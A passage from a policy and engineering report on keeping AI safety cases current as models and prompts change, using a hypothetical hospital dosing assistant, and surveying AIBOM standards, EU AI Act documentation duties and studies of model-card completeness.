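Ordinary change control can also miss a model update. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release of a new model version is not a change event inside the customer's organisation, so nothing there starts a review. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which is about industrial control, warns that cloud models may change without notice even when the provider numbers its versions. It advises operators to log the model's identifier with every decision and to replay a set of recorded faults at every update. However, the identifier won't reveal a change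 unless the provider updates it, and operators can't respond to an update they don't know about. The hospital would do better to also replay its test questions on a fixed schedule.

Srivastava gives every item of evidence a review date. Somebody reviews the item on that date or when a listed input changes, whichever comes first. The date limits how long the hospital can rely on old evidence after a silent update.

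An incomplete manifest causes a similar problem. If the hospital's manifest omits the sampling settings, the software will not connect a change in those settings to the test, even if a technician records the change. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence that lists no inputs needs a new test after any change above the smallest size. This requirement does not apply to a manifest that lists four of its five inputs, so a partial manifest can be more misleading than an empty one.

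### Changes that make no difference

The check also flags evidence that is still good. Prompts 13, 14 and 15 might have fixed a spelling mistake, updated a telephone number and added a greeting. Tool list 4 might include a staff directory unrelated to doses. The version numbers show only that something changed, so Jaradat and Graydon treat flagged evidence as suspect and leave engineers to decide whether it is still good.

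Later researchers tried to narrow the list. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) turn each piece of evidence into a number or a logical condition, so that a query can find the evidence that a change invalidates. They illustrate this with a camera-based emergency brake on a factory vehicle. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a tool by Kokaly and colleagues that marks each part of a safety case for reuse, rechecking or revision. It also describes a tool by Annable and colleagues that still relies on people to remove false alarms.

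With language models, it is hard to tell in advance which changes are harmless. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, warns that even small changes of wording can alter a model's behaviour across many inputs, and says that every prompt change needs its own evaluation before release. Srivastava is more relaxed. His default table sets the response by the size of the change and by how much the evidence depends on the part that changed:

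| How much the evidence depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Hardly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In his worked example, a patch to the system prompt has no effect on any of the evidence. That may be right for a patch that changes a telephone number, but the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on a language model. Deleting the word "not" from the ward assistant's instructions could also count as a patch. The hospital would be safer if it treated any edit to the dosing instructions as at least a minor change and counted its lookup test as critically dependent on the prompt.

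Small changes also add up. If reviewers compare prompt 13 with 12, then 14 with 13, then 15 with 14, they may approve each change without comparing 15 with 12. Srivastava acknowledges that his rules don't handle this and suggests that organisations set a limit on accumulated changes. Reviewers can already use the manifest to compare the current prompt with the tested version, since it records that version as well as the one before the latest edit.

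### Rerun the test, argue, or withdraw the claim

When a test is easy to run, the simplest answer is to rerun it. The rerun should use the combination now on the ward, because prompt 15 and tool list 4 could together cause a failure that neither causes alone. *AI Assurance* recommends changing one thing at a time when both the model and the prompt are new. That would help the hospital find the cause of a failure, but a clean result for each change separately would not support a claim about the two together.

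The number of trials a rerun needs depends on how strong the claim is. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, while a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. If the hospital made the stronger claim and reran the test after each of its three prompt changes, it would need 8,985 trials. It could combine old trials with new ones only if it first showed that the change between them made no difference.

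An argument that a change is harmless is strongest when the claim depends on something that didn't change. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that carry out statistical analyses. A new model, an edited prompt or a provider's update needs no new test if the system can still choose only from the same permitted analyses and an already validated rule limits false positives whichever one it chooses. On the ward, the claim that no nurse sees a dose that isn't in the database can rest on the filter even if the prompt changes, but the claim that the assistant looks up every dose depends on the model's own behaviour.

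Existing logs are enough to answer part of the question. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay an AI agent's recorded sessions to estimate what would happen under a proposed change, such as a stricter safety gate. Where the agent would have acted exactly as before, the log already contains the outcome. For other sessions, they may need to rerun the agent from a saved state. In one experiment, they could not decide from a log of 7,200 sessions whether to approve either of two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal, because the log didn't show what the agent would do next. The hospital would have the same problem with a stricter dose filter. It could tell from its logs which past answers the new filter would block, but not what the assistant would write next.

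If the hospital can neither rerun the test in time nor defend the old result, it has to withdraw the claim. In Srivastava's scheme, a claim whose evidence has become invalid goes back to "unresolved", which does not count as safe. Evidence that only needs a retest can support the existing approval until a deadline, but it can't support giving the system more authority. *Recursive Governance* proposes a stricter rule that suspends an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again.

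The hospital can withdraw a claim without switching off the assistant. It could stop the assistant from stating doses, let it answer other questions, and narrow the claim to match. Which option is reasonable depends largely on what happens if the hospital is wrong. A weak argument that a new greeting is harmless may be good enough for a system that finds meeting rooms, but not for the ward assistant, because its mistakes could kill somebody.

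### The continuous-evolution pattern

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring after release. Many also did not state how recent the evidence had to be. For systems that keep changing, they propose the continuous-evolution pattern, a reusable outline for a safety case whose main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update.

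The claim has a versioned scope, meaning it names the versions and limits it covers. Three arguments support it. First, the developer shows that it controls how updates go out and can roll them back. Second, it shows that the new configuration does no worse than the old one on the same safety tests. Third, after release, it checks safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, against limits set in advance. Each result is dated and linked to earlier versions, and an audit trail records who approved the revised case.

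For the ward assistant, one indicator could be the share of doses that appear without a lookup, with an alert if it exceeds 1% in any week. This indicator can reveal a silent update that the manifest check would miss, because it measures what the assistant does. It could still miss a failure that affects only a rare drug no nurse asks about that week.

To compare configurations, Lee and colleagues ask for "no statistically significant degradation", but a small test can satisfy this even when the system has become much worse. If the old configuration skipped the lookup once in 100 questions and the new one skipped it four times, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.37, so the update would pass. Elsewhere in the same work, they use a better standard, which requires the developer to show with a stated confidence that the new system is worse by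 no more than a set margin. Even then, a system that gets half a percentage point worse at each of ten updates ends up five points worse, so the developer should also compare it with a fixed earlier version.

Indicators also go out of date. *Recursive Governance* describes a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline from an earlier model. After a model change, the monitor may raise false alarms or give false reassurance. The limit set for an indicator may also turn out to be wrong. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which covers automated vehicles, calls for an investigation whenever an indicator crosses its limit, and allows that the investigation may lead to new assumptions rather than a new argument. This is sensible as long as developers can't raise the limit just to stop the alarm.

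Nobody has yet shown that the pattern works. Lee and colleagues' case study of an AI that helps score government tenders uses a different pattern from the same collection.

### Hazard logs and derived requirements

Feakins and colleagues think that developers start safety cases for the most advanced AI models too late. Most of the examples they examine are made just before release and rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing.

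They want AI developers to adopt two tools from those industries. A hazard log is a running list of hazards an organisation must deal with, often linked to a tracking system that assigns the work. Derived safety requirements are specific requirements that engineers work out from broader duties in laws and standards. The ward assistant's log might have an entry for doses outside the safe range, listing the requirement that every dose come from a fresh lookup, the 299-question test as evidence, and the person responsible.

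Both tools would make stale evidence easier to deal with. When the software flags the test, the log shows which hazard is open again and who has to act. A new prompt can invalidate the 299 answers, but the requirement that the assistant look up every dose still holds, so the hospital knows what to test next. Mylius notes a similar benefit of building a safety case from an STPA, which makes it straightforward to see which parts of the case need revision after the system changes.

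Feakins and colleagues say that AI developers already do something close to hazard logging when they publish evaluations and system cards. That seems generous, since a report on one release doesn't have to track a hazard through to its resolution. Derived requirements are harder, as they admit, because AI lacks the established standards that other industries derive theirs from. Their example is a diagram of a safety argument about two hazards, which illustrates the approach but doesn't test it.

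### Cost and paperwork

All this upkeep may take more work than organisations are willing to do. An outside team needed about four person-months just to review one Google DeepMind safety case, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, says that certifying a system from scratch after every patch can't keep pace with weekly updates. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), safety cases traditionally assume that the system is fairly stable and that people manage changes to it, and AI agents undermine both assumptions.

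A related worry is that the work becomes a ritual. Safety engineers call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety" and one that nobody opens after approval "shelf-ware." Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies to cases made late in development as confirmation.

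Researchers who automate the tracing aim to avoid redoing the whole safety case after each change. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) argues for automatically identifying which claims each change affects, which evidence remains usable and what needs replacing. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) labels each piece of evidence with the effort needed to produce it again. Software then reruns the checks that take little effort, and people spend their time on the claims with the highest stakes.

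Srivastava's invented example suggests how much retesting dependency records could avoid. He applies four changes to a customer-service agent with four items of evidence, which makes 16 combinations. Ten need no action, two need a review, three need a retest, and in one the evidence becomes invalid. However, he chose the dependencies himself to reproduce an earlier table, and he says the burden of keeping these records at scale is unknown. Real systems may have more evidence that depends critically on the model, in which case a new model would require most of the tests to be rerun at once. The white paper on military software describes a tool closer to practical use, the Evidential Tool Bus, which writes a new, timestamped record at each patch, but it rates the tool as a prototype with only civilian validation.

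Automation helps less with the paperwork problem. Software can find and rerun the 299-question test, but it can't tell whether those were the right questions for a children's ward. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) leaves that judgement to people. In its example, a manufacturer changes how an infusion pump detects a blocked tube, and a language model gathers the related requirements, FMEA entries, test results and complaints. Experts then review the model's proposals. If they approve every proposal without reading it, the hospital that buys the pump will get an up-to-date safety case that nobody has checked.

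## What documentation standards and laws require

A hospital that wants to retest its AI assistant after every change depends on its suppliers to report the changes. A mix of laws, standards and voluntary guidelines determines whether suppliers have to do this, and few of them are meant for hazard analysis. Cybersecurity agencies mostly want to find products that contain a vulnerable component, and European regulators want to know whether a product complies with the law.

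The four broadest lists of what to document come from the G7 and the EU. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and settings that make up an AI system. The other three lists are annexes to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out what the documentation of a high-risk system must contain. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) covers what developers must be able to show regulators, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page covers what they must give to companies that build the model into a product.

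| List | Training data | Version running | Fine-tuning history | Deployment configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements | Origin, collection, processing, labelling and a hash | Version, date of last update and a hash | Parent model, kinds of training, datasets used | Components, data flows, access controls, filters |
| Annex IV | Provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning | System version and its relation to earlier ones | How the provider modified pre-trained systems, and later changes | Architecture, links to other systems, human oversight |
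| Annex XI | Type, provenance, selection and curation | Release date | Training process; fine-tuning by name only for the most capable models | Tasks and kinds of system the model suits |
| Annex XII | Type, provenance and curation | Release date | Nothing specific | How the model connects to other software |

All four lists cover training data fairly well. They are weakest on deployment configuration, and none includes the system prompt or the sampling settings. The G7 list, the only voluntary one, is also the only one that includes a hash of the model. A reviewer could use the hash to confirm that the file on a server is the file in the record.

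### The AI bill of materials

An AIBOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a program and the smaller components inside those. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, an organisation can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that component. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with 17 partner organisations, sets the baseline for all software. The baseline includes each component's producer, name, version, hash and licence, and the other components it needs. An SBOM can meet this baseline without listing files that contain no code, which on the ward would include the system prompt.

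CISA applies the baseline to AI software but adds no fields for models or data. The G7 list does, with 50 elements in seven clusters:

- Metadata describes the AIBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with what tool.
- System-level properties cover the system's components, the data that flows between them and the intended application.
- The models cluster identifies each model and describes its training and its lineage, the chain of parent and child models that fine-tuning produces.
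- Dataset properties include where the data came from, how sensitive it is and what the developer used it for.
- Infrastructure covers the software and hardware that the system runs on.
- Security properties cover safeguards, certifications and known vulnerabilities.
- Key performance indicators cover resistance to attack and operational measures such as uptime.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an element for how far a system makes its own decisions but left it off the list, noting that countries may address autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. A hazard analyst would need that information. If the hospital connected its assistant to an infusion pump, the data-flow element would show the pump, but no element would show whether a nurse had to approve each dose. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from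 the French cybersecurity agency, describes the list as likely to need adapting as AI develops.

The G7 list specifies what information to record but doesn't set a file format. CISA identifies CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used formats. Since version 1.5, released in 2023, CycloneDX has treated a machine learning model as a type of component and allowed a structured model card to be attached to it. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and for datasets since version 3.0, released in 2024, and can record which dataset was used to train a model. It also has optional fields for whether a system can act without human involvement and for a safety risk rating. The rating is a single word on a four-step scale, so it gives the result of a risk assessment without the reasoning.

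### An invented entry

The ward assistant's supplier might send the hospital an AIBOM that includes these lines:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Ward Assistant 2.3 |
| Model version and last update | 4, 14 May 2026 |
| Model hash (SHA-256) | 9f2c…e71a |
| Lineage | Open-weight base model, version 3.1 |
| Training properties | Two rounds of supervised fine-tuning |
| Dataset A | 30,000 questions and answers from adult wards |
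| Dataset B | 1,200 short answers by the supplier's staff |
| Data flow | Nurse to model, model to drug database, model to nurse |
| Security controls | Role-based access; output filter, version 2 |

A hazard analyst can use this entry to write the loss scenario about adult doses for children and to see that a lookup test from April predates the model's last update. A technician with access to the weights can compute their hash and compare it with the one in the entry. If the supplier ran the model on its own servers, the hospital would have no file to check.

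The entry does not state that most of the short answers in dataset B give a dose without a database lookup, and the phrase "short answers" gives an analyst no particular reason to suspect it. The data-flow line shows a connection to the database but not whether the model uses it every time. The instruction to use it every time is in the system prompt, which the entry omits. There is also no dedicated element for the share of questions on which the assistant skips the lookup, because the performance cluster covers security and operations.

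Some elements can be links, such as a link to a model card that describes the training. This saves work, but the supplier can edit the linked page after the review, so the hospital would need to save a dated copy with the AIBOM.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a high-risk system must have technical documentation before it goes on the market, and the provider must keep that documentation up to date. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

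Annex IV requires the provider to explain its main design choices, including its assumptions about the people on whom it intends the system to be used. The provider must describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk to health and safety, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale. It must also describe any changes it has planned in advance and show how the system will continue to comply. The ward assistant's supplier would have to disclose that it started from someone else's model and explain how it modified that model. These requirements cover much of the information the hospital's committee was missing.

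Two details limit the annex's use for tracing stale evidence. The provider must describe "relevant changes" over the system's life, but the annex doesn't define "relevant", so a supplier could honestly regard 1,200 short answers as a change of style. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible, but they don't have to identify the checkpoint tested, so a reviewer may have to work out from dates which model a test covered.

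The annex also describes the system as the provider supplies it. If the hospital's technicians later rewrite the system prompt, the provider's documentation won't include the new wording unless someone sends it to the provider.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. If the ward assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, the later date applies.

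Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Judging whether a design has changed significantly requires knowing what it was on the starting date, so a provider that kept no records before then may be unable to tell.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

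The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay them. The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes what each audience receives. Developers must keep the Annex XI documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Companies that want to build on the model get the shorter Annex XII information, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

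Annex XI of the EU AI Act covers a model's design, training process and data. For models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, it also covers evaluation results, adversarial testing and adaptations such as fine-tuning. Annex XII covers the information given to companies that build the model into their own systems. It requires the type and provenance of the training data but does not list test results. However, Article 53 also requires that the information give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do.

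Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from preparing the other two sets of documents unless the model carries systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary. The ward assistant's supplier started from an open-weight model, so it may have no right to the Annex XII information. It can inspect and test the weights, which most customers of a closed model can't do, but the weights don't include a record of the data used to train them.

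Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025). Its transparency chapter covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to every general-purpose model. Its safety and security chapter covers the part of Annex XI that applies to models with systemic risk.

The Code also requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators appropriate access to a model, information about it, and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it doesn't specify what is appropriate. It refers to best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. They propose to read these as three levels:

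| Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| State of the art | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of words | Substantial | Releases with significant gains in capability |
| More innovative | Full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability |

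The relevant information includes training data, deployment configurations, internal test results and details of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can interpret a company's results better if they know whether the tests used a fine-tuned variant of the model. Their proposed levels of information for evaluators are not binding. The levels are also partly circular, because if a developer calls a release a minor update, evaluators might receive only minimal information, which may be too little to check that claim.

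### Rules in the United States

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes federal rules on SBOMs that vary by type of product. The strictest apply to medical devices. Since March 2023, makers of what the law calls "cyber devices" have had to include an SBOM when they apply for approval, and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient. Federal policy has loosened for most other software. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its requirement for agencies to collect security attestations from suppliers and let each agency decide whether to collect them based on risk.

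The federal rules concern software in general, but two California laws apply directly to AI records. AB 2013, enacted in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data was collected, how it was processed, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The developer must post it before releasing a system to the public and again before any substantial modification, which can include fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance. The update rule is useful to hazard analysts because it covers fine-tuning, though the developer first judges whether a change is material.

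SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions on use. The largest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law requires a hash of the model or a record of how a customer has configured it, so they don't help a hospital identify the system on its wards.

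### Which standards require an analysis

A supplier can fill in every element of an AIBOM, or all the Annex XII information, without considering how its system could hurt someone. Annex IV is different because it includes a description of the risk management system required by Article 9 of the AI Act, under which the provider has to identify and analyse known and foreseeable risks.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including a risk assessment, and organisations can seek certification under it. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that both standards primarily address narrow AI and largely predate general-purpose systems.

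The meaning of "risk" also varies between standards. In ISO 31000, a general standard, it means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so it can include opportunities. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which uses the safety engineers' sense of risk and starts from hazards. An analyst who receives a "risk assessment" from a supplier should therefore check whose losses it covers. The most useful standard for the ward assistant may be ISO 14971, under which medical device manufacturers identify hazards and estimate the resulting risks.

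Under the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations should describe why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of the setting matter. The framework also covers risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a method such as STPA. Ziosi and colleagues point out that descriptions of intended use leave a gap because most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a system.

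### Who can see the record

Annex IV documentation, the EU's most detailed record, goes to national authorities and to notified bodies, which certify products. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get it through market regulators when their work requires it. The hospital, as a deployer, would receive the instructions for use but would have no automatic right to the training history that its medicines committee needs.

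The hospital also has no right to the information that a model's developer gives the assistant's supplier. Annex XII covers information for companies that integrate the model into a system. The supplier can pass on what it learns, subject to any confidentiality terms, but Annex XII doesn't require it to.

Contracts can fill some of this gap. Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers with higher-risk uses consider requiring timely AIBOM updates when models, datasets or components change. A large hospital group may be able to insist on such a clause, but a single clinic may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Morgan Lewis also notes that the G7 elements partly overlap with Annex IV, so a supplier preparing for the EU rules could reuse much of the work.

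### What triggers an update

CISA has the most specific rule for updates. It calls for a new SBOM with every software version or update, and a revised one whenever the author finds an error or learns more about a component. The EU requires documentation to be kept "up to date" but sets no deadline, so the provider decides when the documents no longer match the system.

Like the manifest check, CISA's rule can miss a model that the supplier retrains under its old label. CISA also acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that issuing a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots through an automated interface, but does not specify how often. The rule is therefore least settled for cloud-hosted models, which are the ones the hospital most needs it to cover.

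### Whether anyone checks it

A digital signature on an SBOM lets the recipient verify who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents were true when signed. CISA places checks of accuracy and completeness outside the scope of its minimum elements, though it also says recipients can now expect SBOM data to be accurate because the tools have improved. That expectation is more reasonable for ordinary software than for AI models, because a scanner can detect a library that an SBOM omits but can't list a model's training datasets from its weights file.

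One of CISA's rules requires an author who leaves a required field empty to state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The hospital that called a supplier about a blank version number would then know what to ask. If the supplier doesn't know which version it installed, the hospital can have somebody inspect the server. If the supplier is withholding the number, the hospital can ask for it in confidence or buy from someone else. The rule wouldn't help with the other supplier's record, because that supplier filled in the wrong version believing it was correct.

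In the EU, a notified body will examine some high-risk systems before sale. But for most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and an authority may look at the documentation only if it has a reason to. The Omnibus adds some deterrence for systems that the AI Office supervises directly, though this still depends on an official asking for the relevant information. The AI Office can fine a company that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and can impose repeated penalties to make it cooperate with an inspection.

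### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have reasons to resist these demands. Training methods and data sources can be valuable trade secrets, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even limited access can expose them. Evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to infer details of its architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

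The US Commerce Department gave way to a similar objection in its rule on connected cars, which restricts certain Chinese and Russian components. According to Morgan Lewis, the proposed rule would have required companies to file a bill of materials every year, but the department dropped this requirement after companies commented that the information was sensitive. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep supporting documents, which the department can request.

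This objection is stronger against publication than against review. A reviewer can read a training history under a confidentiality agreement, and Article 53 already requires EU authorities to protect the trade secrets they receive. Some fields are also less sensitive than others. A competitor can learn almost nothing about how to build a model from its hash. Recording that the 30,000 examples came from "adult wards" discloses far less than sharing the examples, and it is enough to write the loss scenario about children. With confidential review, though, everyone else has to trust that the reviewer read the documents carefully.

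Security is a better reason for withholding some details even from reviewers. Details of how a safety filter works, and which tricks get past it, could help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as document rooms on company premises, temporary accounts that switch off automatically, and logs of every file an auditor opens. They conclude that companies can probably manage the risks. They argue largely by analogy, and they concede that some newer technical tools for private access are still too inefficient or cumbersome to use reliably at scale. The hospital's analyst could avoid much of the problem by asking for the filter's version and test results instead of its rules.

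Small developers object mainly to the cost of writing the records, answering questions about them and keeping them current. The EU lets small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger ones, provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This is sensible if the form simplifies how the information is presented but still requires all of it. A ten-person supplier can build a system that gives a fatal dose, so a firm's size is a poor guide to how much a reviewer needs to know.

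Software can do some of this work by computing hashes and recording version numbers and dates each time a developer builds a new release. The engineer who trained the assistant on short answers still has to explain why, but one sentence is enough and takes a minute to write at the time. If the supplier waits until a regulator asks in 2028, the engineer may have left and the file of examples may be gone.

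## How complete published documentation is

The EU's documentation duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet and the G7's AIBOM elements are voluntary, so much of what a hospital can learn about a model today depends on what the developer chose to publish. Researchers have measured these disclosures on Hugging Face, at large AI companies, and for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. In each case they calculated how much of a list of items the public information covered. Both the lists and the results vary widely.

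### AIBOMs for 97,940 models

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, carried out the largest of these counts. They collected the records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate an AIBOM from the model's public page and files. Because the tool wrote the AIBOMs, rather than the developers, the study measures how much a program could find in what the developers had published.

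The tool also scores each AIBOM out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories, each with a maximum number of points, and calculates the points for a category as

*S = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × maximum points*

It then adds the five results and deducts 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, or 20% if four or more are missing. It deducts another 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing.

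The mean score was 54.31. The category means show where the points came from:

| Category | Maximum points | Mean share of fields present | Mean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

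The published mean is about 5% below this total, which is what one would expect if most records lost 5% for missing important fields.

Every record had all the required fields, but this is little evidence of how well developers document their models, because the tool can supply those fields when it creates the file. They are the name and version of the file format, a serial number, and the version of the AIBOM itself. Having them gives every record 20 points. A record with the median result in every category except the model card, where it had nothing, would score 52.6 points before the penalty and 50 after it. The median record scored 54.1, about four points more. A hospital that saw a score of 50 might assume that the record has half of what it needs, when it could contain nothing from the model card.

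The individual fields are more useful to a hazard analyst than the score:

| Field | Records with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 24,884 | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |

About five in six records list no technical limitations, and nine in ten have no safety-risk assessment. Nearly all of them have a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found content beyond placeholder text in only 211 of these descriptions. They did not check other fields for placeholder text, so some of the entries for limitations and safety could also be empty, which would make the real gaps larger.

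Models with one kind of documentation tend to have others. Of the models with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49% list technical limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither. Of the 18,667 models with no licence, dataset or paper, barely 1% have a safety-risk assessment. A supplier choosing an open-weight model can check for a licence and a paper in a minute, so it could treat their absence as a warning sign.

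The highest score, 68.7, went to 269 models. Many are redistributed copies of well-known models, such as Llama and Gemma, that were compressed to run on smaller machines. Compression can change how a model behaves. If the person who compressed a model also copied its card, the limitations and test results on the card would describe the original model, but the score would be the same as if they described the compressed one.

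The published field results have no entry for the parent model or for later rounds of fine-tuning, so the study can't show how many of these records would let the hospital's committee write the loss scenarios about the 30,000 adult-ward examples or the 1,200 short answers.

### Model cards in 2022 and since

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them, or about 43%. Those models received 90.5% of all downloads, so popular models usually had a card.

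The team searched the cards by keyword to see which sections developers had filled in. The training section was the most common, appearing in 74.3% of cards. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

Sections did not always contain the information a reviewer would look for in them. A training section appeared in 74.3% of the cards, but only 32.7% of those sections described the training data, which is about 24% of all the cards. Developers wrote more often about training settings, such as the number of passes through the data.

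The share of cards with a limitations section in 2022 is close to the 16.74% of records that list technical limitations in the 2026 study, but the two figures don't show a trend because they come from different samples. Liang and colleagues counted only models that had a card, regardless of popularity, while the 2026 study covered models with more than 100 downloads, with or without a card. The 2026 study also reports safety-risk assessments separately and checks for placeholder text. Nothing in it suggests that developers have become much better at recording limitations as the site has grown to nearly 40 times its 2022 size.

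In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% included some information on safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias or uses to avoid, but many of the passages on safety and bias were superficial.

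That 65% is far above the 9.76% of AIBOMs with a safety-risk assessment. The smaller study counted even a passing remark about safety as a mention, while the AIBOM tool had to find information that fit a particular field. Finding it is hard because developers use different headings. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 section names in the cards they examined, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

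This may also explain why none of the 97,940 records in the AIBOM study has an entry for intended use or for information about training. Some developers probably wrote about these topics, since three-quarters of the 2022 cards had a training section. The tool probably doesn't search for this information or can't recognise it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The metadata category seems to have the same problem. Two of its five fields are almost always present and the other three almost never, so nearly every record gets exactly 40%. The model-card average of 19.51% therefore probably understates what developers wrote, but it is still a fair measure of what an organisation would get if it relied on this tool to produce its AIBOMs.

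Better model cards can be quick to write. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee on Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average and was about 600 words long. However, an outsider can't add a training history that the developer never published.

### Large developers

Large AI companies publish much longer documentation than most Hugging Face users do, but it can still leave out basic facts. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about one flagship model each. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the research team compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

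The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

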